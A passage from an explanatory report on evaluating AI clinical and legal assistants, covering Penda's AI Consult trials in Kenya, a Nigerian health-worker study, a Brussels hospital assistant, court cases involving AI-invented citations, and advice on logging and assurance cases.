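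Officers had to click a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The version tested in 2025 runs automatically when an officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. The software sends the model the record so far, a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of what should trigger an alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average.

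Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. The alert prompted her to go back to him and listen with a stethoscope. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

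Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Early prompts also raised red alerts for so many missing details of the patient's history that Penda feared officers would stop reading the alerts, so it relaxed the threshold. A missing vital sign, such as temperature, still triggered a red alert.

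### The quality improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, chosen at random, had AI Consult. For the others, the tool ran silently, and the software recorded the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579.

At first the alerts changed little. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of some part of the record still found a serious problem. This share began at 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them sound, and in March began a campaign to get officers to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Each officer saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. Managers also asked officers to write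 their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicine. The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

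| Type of error | First month, before coaching | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that, in the main period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The tool improved the records by a worthwhile amount, but the reviewers still found a treatment error in about half the visits where clinicians had access to it.

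Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it does not explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only what the officers had written. When Korom and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the same kind of records, the estimated fall in treatment errors was 21.5% instead of 12.7%. They suggest this could be an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, since the officers had been revising their notes in response to a similar model. The physicians' ratings could be inflated for the same reason, though probably by less. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters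 at the end of the study, compared with 490) and had longer visits (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0).

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and about four in ten answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had got the medicine they expected.

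OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped with the analysis, and all but one of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. A valuable next step was therefore a trial with a different funder and an outcome that was not taken from the written record.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial of AI Consult at all 16 clinics four days after that rollout ended (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the paper's authors held stock options in Penda.

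The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who did not know the assignments telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the assignments, decided which reported events counted.

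Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. These raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, or slightly more failures with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so the adjusted result suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

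### When raw and adjusted figures disagree

Such a reversal can happen when the two groups have different mixes of patients. The researchers randomised officers, who worked at different clinics and saw different numbers of people. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is.

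A made-up example with two clinics shows the effect. The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each of them.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Total | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The total is worse with the tool only because most of the patients seen with it were at clinic A, an effect called Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by giving each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate, which also reduces the influence of one busy officer with many failures.

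The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it was the planned analysis. But it rests on 196 failures spread over 16 clinics and 103 officers, and its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because the method used pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The group with the tool had eight more failures than the group without it. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, and readers could easily have concluded that the group with the tool had fewer.

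### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care could be expected to halve failures, especially if they only offer advice.

If the tool really prevents 23% of failures, groups of this size would have about 94 failures without it and 72 with it, a gap of 22. The standard deviation of that gap from chance alone is about 13, or 16 with the trial's allowance for patients who share an officer. A trial of this size would therefore miss such an effect more often than it detected it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would need about 36,000 patients, four times the number planned, by the usual formula and with the same allowances.

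The paper attributes the limited precision partly to fewer failures than expected. But the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly the rate assumed in the plan, so the main problem was the size of the effect the trial was designed to detect.

Hospital admissions and deaths are more important outcomes and even rarer. There were 14 among patients whose officer had the tool and 17 among the others. Simulations done for the researchers indicated that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the paper's authors, put the figure at about 139,000 when speaking to NPR. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a dilemma for trial designers, because measures that are easy to attribute to the model tend to matter less to patients, while mortality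 matters a great deal but depends on many other things.

The rarity of serious harm also limits what the trial can establish about safety. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 admissions and deaths to the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues call it safe in the paper's summary. Even if the tool caused no serious harm in 4,693 patients, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and does not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

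### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the tool had a clear effect on these ratings. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from a research centre involved in the trial, put this finding in its headline.

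Other measures of the officers' practice hardly changed. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics to patients with a fever, or at avoiding malaria drugs for patients without a positive test. They were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

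A separate review of 1,000 red alerts helps to explain why good advice may have had so little effect.

| Physicians' judgement of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 alerts (4.2%). Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Because officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, they must have ignored it or followed it only partly in at least 521 of those 716.

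The experiments described earlier mostly concerned automation bias, but at Penda the greater loss apparently came from advice that officers should have accepted but did not. These judgements also came from the record, so an officer may sometimes have had a good but unrecorded reason for not following the advice. Because the physicians reviewed only red alerts, their figures do not show how often the model gave a green tick to a visit that contained a serious mistake.

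### The Nigerian study

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of people who read a patient's record with those of people who had seen the patient. The study ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers who held three-year diplomas.

Each of 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan of tests, diagnoses and treatment. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Next, a physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the patient, so neither the health worker's plan nor the model's advice affected care. Afterwards, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because a software error had put the original plan first for the early patients, the researchers used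 only the ratings for the later patients, about 450.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little benefit, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in 63% of the revised ones. Diagnoses did not improve. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose by about a quarter.

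Academic doctors also reviewed the written notes for 59 patients. These patients were chosen because the physician who saw them had found the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The table compares the academic doctors' ratings with those of the physicians who saw the patients.

| | Academic doctors, from the notes | Physicians who had examined the patients |
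|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice, in percentage points | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Change in plans that risked long-term harm, in percentage points | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Judged the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Judged the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The academic doctors clearly preferred the revised plans, but the examining physicians did not. There were too few patients to measure this difference precisely, and the two groups' estimates for long-term harm are close. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. Alternatively, the examining physicians may have known from talking to a patient that the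 extra treatment was unlikely to work or did not address the reason for the visit.

To get a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. After the model's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming malaria before treating it, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the drug.

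Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive (3.7%). About 11% of the patients tested for anaemia in the study had it, so the model's advice did worse than picking patients from this group at random. Of 15 added tests for urinary infection, one was positive. The share of cases with the wrong treatment for these three conditions barely changed.

### How well the health workers filtered the advice

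The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort them by whether they would bring the plan closer to the examining physician's or move it further away. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away, so their judgement added almost nothing overall. The rates for each type of suggestion, calculated from the published counts, vary more.

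| Type of suggestion | Followed, if it brought the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Health workers were fairly selective about prescriptions and advice to patients, but were hardly selective about tests. The overall gap is small partly because many helpful suggestions concerned the history and examination, which health workers rarely changed. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, since physicians missed most cases of anaemia too.

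Another possible explanation was that the model had too little information because the health workers had not asked the right questions. To test this, the researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

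### A better record is not always better care

The three studies used different staff, comparisons and judges.

| | Penda quality improvement study | Penda trial | Nigerian study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clinicians with and without the tool | Clinicians with and without the tool | The same health worker before and after advice |
| Improvement judged from notes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 59 selected cases |
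| Improvement by other measures | None detected in patients' reports | None detected in treatment failures | Little or none, by direct examination and laboratory tests |

Notes can improve without any change in care, because a reviewer can't tell from them whether an officer failed to ask a question or just didn't record the answer. Suppose an officer asks about drug allergies, hears that there are none and writes nothing. A reviewer may mark this as an error in history-taking. If an alert then prompts the officer to type "no known allergies", the error disappears from the record but the patient's care is the same. An alert may also improve care by prompting an officer to ask a question or do an examination they would have skipped, as when one prompted Njeri to listen to a baby's heart. A reviewer would see the same kind of improvement in the notes in both cases. This may help explain why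 the largest improvement in the first Penda study was in history and examination, the part of a visit that depends most on what the clinician writes down.

AI Consult may have improved patients' health as well as the notes, though only the evidence for better notes is strong. Reviewers in the first study also found fewer inappropriate medicines, and a prescription affects a patient's treatment as well as the record. The trial's result is compatible with a useful reduction in treatment failures.

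A hospital that tests its blood-thinner assistant should therefore include at least one measure that the assistant can't improve by changing the notes. The hospital could have a pharmacist see a random sample of patients and work out the right dose independently, or compare the doses dispensed with the patients' latest blood tests. Satisfaction surveys would be a poor substitute, because the Nigerian health workers gave high ratings to advice that made little difference.

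### Objections and replies

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. Penda chose it partly because it was fast. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to do better. A newer model might well find more mistakes and raise fewer pointless alerts. However, about 92% of the red-alert advice was already safe and appropriate, and officers fully followed less than a fifth of it. A better model would not solve that problem unless its alerts also led more officers to act.

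Coaching might explain the difference between the two studies' results. In the first study, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became clear only after Penda began its campaign, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The trial is therefore a better guide to what happens when a hospital installs such a tool and leaves staff to use it as they like. Staff goodwill alone does not appear to be enough to reduce errors. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 42 Penda staff on the earlier version, and officers saw it as an aid that made them more thorough without taking over their decisions.

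Agweyu and colleagues also point out that officers in the two groups shared clinics and could learn from each other, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The first study may have shrunk it further. That study ended only four days before the trial began, and officers with the tool had begun to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of them joined the trial's control group, they may have kept the habit.

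Another of their explanations is that Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement. This is less convincing, because reviewers in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. The Nigerian plans also had plenty of room for improvement.

The 14-day follow-up was too short to detect benefits that take years, such as strokes prevented by treating high blood pressure. But those benefits would first require more diagnoses or more treatment, and the trial found no increase in either. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the relevant patients with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference compatible with chance.

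The results from Kenya and Nigeria can't show whether the net benefit would be larger or smaller with more highly trained users. Hospital doctors may be better at telling good advice from bad, as the physicians who used CORA were, but they also make fewer mistakes for a tool to correct.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital studies are at an earlier stage. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (August 2026) reported a pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. The pilot found that the system could be introduced safely, but that clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. Results from a tool's first few days may therefore be a poor guide to its later use.

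A month earlier, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported much more favourable claims about a system of the same name at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. Its developers said that it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Waiting times also depend on staffing and the number of patients, so testing such claims requires a comparison with similar departments or periods without the system.

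Randomised evidence on patients' outcomes in hospitals may take longer. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup plans to assign 1,000 intensive-care patients to care with or without advice from a language model in its registered trial, *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*. The registry entry contains no results. Basu's *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* discusses a trial of a chatbot that patients use before they see a specialist, which is a different task from advising the clinician who decides. There seem to be no comparable field trials with lawyers or public officials.

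The intensive-care trial's main outcome is a combined count of medical errors, and the staff will know which patients are in which group. Errors are more common than deaths, so 1,000 patients may be enough to find a difference. But if reviewers identify the errors only from the notes, the results could be ambiguous in the same way as Penda's.

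## Records from deployed systems and reported failures

A field trial follows a tool for a fixed period in a chosen setting. Records from ordinary use accumulate for as long as the tool is used, so they can include cases too rare to appear in a trial of a few thousand patients. They can also reveal unplanned uses and drift (gradual change in the users, questions or data). Few of these records become public, and most of those that do are usage figures or reports of individual failures, neither of which gives an error rate.

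### An assistant in a Brussels hospital

In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) give one of the fuller accounts of a deployed assistant. They built it for Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, where clinicians open it from the patient's record. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server, so patient data stay inside the hospital and no vendor can change the model without notice.

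Each prompt starts with the date, the user's role, and dated entries for the patient's allergies, chronic conditions and medicines. The software then adds up to 20 of the hospital's documents about the patient, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also fetch the ten most recent letters and reports from other care providers in Brussels, and search the hospital's procedures and selected medical literature. Clinicians can open the sources from a list under each answer. Before an update, the hospital tests the new model on exam questions and its own standard tasks, and a small group of clinicians tries it on real work.

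In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and just over half of these users used it at least weekly. The researchers had the model sort the conversations by purpose.

| Purpose | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
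| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or other clinical decisions | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The share of conversations about diagnosis and other clinical decisions fell by more than half. Some of that change may come from the new users or from slightly different category names, but a test set that matched the pilot would now contain too many diagnostic questions and too few about finding a result in the record. Staff also used the assistant in ways a test designer could easily have overlooked. Geriatricians used it to collect the items for a bleeding-risk score. It found the right data but misinterpreted parts of the score. Radiotherapy doctors wrote and shared their own prompts, so they controlled part of the configuration without ever having tested it.

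The pilot also revealed a fault that no benchmark could have found. A doctor noticed that the assistant never mentioned pathology results. This happened because the hospital's software had not indexed them correctly. Another doctor complained that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive with therapeutic doses of blood thinners.

### Why few complaints prove little

Users could rate any answer. The table compares the two periods, assuming one answer per message.

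| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 815 | about 20,225 |
| Answers rated | 47 (5.8%) | 190 (0.9%) |
| Positive ratings per 1,000 answers | 31 | 4 |
| Negative ratings per 1,000 answers | 27 | 5 |

Complaints fell by about four-fifths and praise fell by even more, probably because people stopped rating answers. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers had been unusually keen and knew they were in a study. A manager who tracked only complaints might conclude instead that the assistant had improved.

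Even diligent users can report only the errors they notice. The doctor who noticed that the pathology results were missing knew they existed, but a colleague new to the patient might not have. Individual ratings can also mislead. One physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had transcribed a surgical procedure wrongly. Another marked a hallucination where the assistant stated that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but which nobody had written down.

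Errors are easier to see when someone is assigned to review answers. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024) describes an early example, a chatbot for cataract patients and those accompanying them. Experts corrected 18.06% of its answers, and about three-quarters of the corrections added missing information. The rate doesn't apply to Brussels, where the users, questions and model were different, but it shows that a system can have many problems that a rating button might never detect.

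Griot and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of conversations. If clinicians at such a hospital read 300 random answers and found errors in six, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. At that rate, 20,225 answers would contain about 400 errors, four times the number of negative ratings. The hospital would therefore learn more about its error rate from a few days of reading than from five months of voluntary feedback.

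### Invented citations in court

Courts are unusual in that an opponent and a judge both have reason to check what a lawyer writes, and judges often publish what they find. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief containing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

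The judge attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, then briefly included its text, with working links to other fake cases. A lawyer who looked up the fake case during those few days might have found it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations since 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. In 2026 there were 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and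 tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly totals account for only about 710 of them, assuming the second-quarter cases were spread evenly across the quarter. The rest were probably older cases that Charlotin found late, so the totals for recent quarters may still rise.

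Counts also vary between sources. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 and Westlaw had attached one to 797. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries by October, including suspected and disputed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The OECD's incident monitor groups news stories, so one entry, *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025), covers many court cases.

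People without a lawyer account for 64% of Lee's entries. Lee warns against reading this as a comparison of error rates, because nobody knows how many people in each group used AI.

### From an AI draft to a filed brief

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described in detail how false quotations had reached it. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his drug trafficking sentence, had a staff member upload lower-court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI tool for lawyers, which produced a first draft of a brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then did the same for a second brief.

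All the cases he cited were real. Three of the quotations were not, and the briefs misdescribed two rulings.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Learn how the tool can fail | Howe said that he was "not familiar" with it |
| Have a lawyer supervise the AI's work | Howe left this to staff |
| Look up each quotation in its source | Three quotations did not appear in the sources cited |
| Read each case for its result and relevance | The brief said that the court had reversed a sentence increase that it had in fact upheld; another case turned on an issue that Farris's appeal did not raise |
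| Check again before the next filing | The second brief repeated two of the false quotations |

A simple text search would have exposed the false quotations, but finding the misdescribed rulings required reading the cases. Nobody did either check during six hours of editing, so time spent on a draft is poor evidence that anyone has verified it.

The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

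In another case, the opposing party found the errors. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026) describes a government lawyer who accidentally saved another document over his brief, panicked, and used AI to rewrite it without checking the quotations. He first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about the false passages one by one. Anyone compiling statistics from his first explanation would have recorded a clerical error. The judge noted that the brief's legal arguments were valid, so a false citation doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong.

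### Advice to governments

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that enforces conditions on jobseekers' welfare payments. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse computer code. Deloitte also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. It later acknowledged that these additional uses had probably contributed to errors in the report.

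Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* show that, three days before the report was delivered, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in its footnotes, under the heading of formatting. Checking links could not reveal that the book cited in footnote 2 of the delivered report did not exist, because the footnote gave no link.

Deloitte delivered the report on 4 July 2025. In August, a welfare academic alerted a journalist to errors in it, and the journalist's questions appear in a second release, also titled *Documents released under FOI*. The report cited two books that did not exist, as their supposed author confirmed, and an article that nobody could find. It also cited a real article under an invented title. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge. The report cited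 paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order as the source, but the order had no such paragraphs.

No one checked the references one by one until then. Many of the entries marked for review had ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date, so AI may not have caused all the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department's first public notice, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. A later notice, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026), announced another corrected version in February 2026.

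Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since much of the review rested on interviews and internal documents. But the legal analysis cited sources that did not exist, so readers could not use them to check it.

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent case three times, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers found the error after the prosecution service sent them the document in October. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports the Guardian's understanding that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. The High Court ruled that the error did not change the outcome.

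The service had made such an error before (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). In the earlier case, two invented authorities passed from one court document to another, and no one had identified them when the court gave permission for the case to proceed (Legal Futures, *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*).

The prosecutor's mistake became known because the boy's lawyers challenged her decision and obtained her reasons. Most briefing notes and internal advice are never read by an opponent looking for errors, so the small number of known cases outside the courts is weak evidence that such errors are rare there.

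### What a count leaves out

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure path exists. After *Farris*, no law firm can assume that a specialist tool from an established publisher will quote cases accurately, or that an experienced lawyer will notice when it doesn't. A firm can use the case to decide where to add a check. It can't use it to estimate how often the failure happens, because the number of reported failures is a product of four quantities:

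**reported failures = uses × P(error) × P(noticed, given error) × P(recorded, given noticed)**

Charlotin's database counts only reported cases, and nobody counts how many filings involve AI. UNC Law Library observes that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it. Charlotin's view that there are not many cases may be right for errors that courts have caught, but the database provides little evidence about errors they have not caught.

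Detection bias can even make a count move in the wrong direction. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client, and the quiet ones are much harder to spot. Suppose that courts catch half of all invented cases but only 5% of real cases that a brief misdescribes. If the number of AI-assisted filings stays the same and better tools invent fewer cases but misdescribe more, the number of recorded errors could fall while the total number rises.

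| | Errors, year 1 | Caught, year 1 | Errors, year 2 | Caught, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Real cases misdescribed | 200 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 110 | 450 | 45 |

In this invented example, the published count falls by 59% while the number of errors rises by an eighth. The real decline in Charlotin's totals may well reflect better tools, but the totals alone can't show whether there were fewer errors or a smaller share of them was recorded. A count can also rise with no increase in errors, for instance if courts start running every brief through a citation checker.

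Delays in recording failures add to the distortion. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public register of failures, created its entry for *Farris* in July, three months after the ruling.

### What to log

An organisation that runs its own tool can count how often it is used and look for errors that nobody reported, but it has to keep enough information about every answer, including those that seem good.

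| Record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Configuration version: model, prompt, search tool, settings | Whether the failure began with a change, and which other answers it may affect |
| The question, and the documents and data retrieved, with editions and dates | Whether the model had the right information |
| The output exactly as the user saw it | Whether the model misstated or left out what it had been given |
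| The user's action: opened a source, accepted, edited or rejected the advice | Whether the person caught the error |
| The outcome, such as the dose dispensed and later blood tests | Whether the error did any harm |

Suppose a doctor reports that the blood-thinner assistant relied on last year's guideline. If the hospital has kept a log, it can look beyond this one report and search 12,000 past answers for that edition. It finds 400 that used it. Pharmacists review these and judge that 30 gave outdated advice, of which doctors corrected 18 and followed 12. The fault therefore affected 0.25% of answers, and doctors caught 60% of the errors. These are the first two factors of the harm formula for this kind of failure. The hospital can also use the log to identify and contact the 12 patients whose doctors followed the outdated advice.

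A search like this finds only faults that someone has already thought of, so the hospital still needs random samples to find others. Griot and colleagues also suggest having a second model flag answers that may be unsafe, and recording indirect signals such as how soon the user asks another question. These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a doctor might quickly ask another question because the first answer was useless or because it was so useful that they wanted more.

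Logging puts patients' privacy at risk. To protect patients' anonymity, the Brussels researchers sorted the pilot conversations by their titles and opening messages and did not read the answers, which is one reason their study has no error rate. A hospital could keep full logs inside its record system, under the same access rules as patients' notes, and let a few authorised clinicians review samples. Staff may also worry that a record of ignored advice will count against them after a bad outcome, so the hospital should decide in advance who can see such records and for what purpose.

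Outcomes are the hardest item to record. A patient may bleed weeks later and go to a different hospital, and some patients on blood thinners bleed even when the advice was right. The hospital therefore needs to follow all its patients on the drug and compare how often harm occurs among those whose doctors used the assistant and those whose doctors didn't. This comparison can still make the assistant look more dangerous than it is if doctors use it mainly for difficult cases.

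## Combining the evidence: assurance cases and what regulators require

A hospital that has tested its assistant, audited the answers and kept logs still has to decide whether doctors should use it. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision in writing, so other people can look for weak points before a patient is harmed. Most of what the US and EU rules on decision support require would fit into an assurance case, though they don't require one as such.

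### How an assurance case works

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds an assurance case from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case if its main claim is that a system is acceptably safe.

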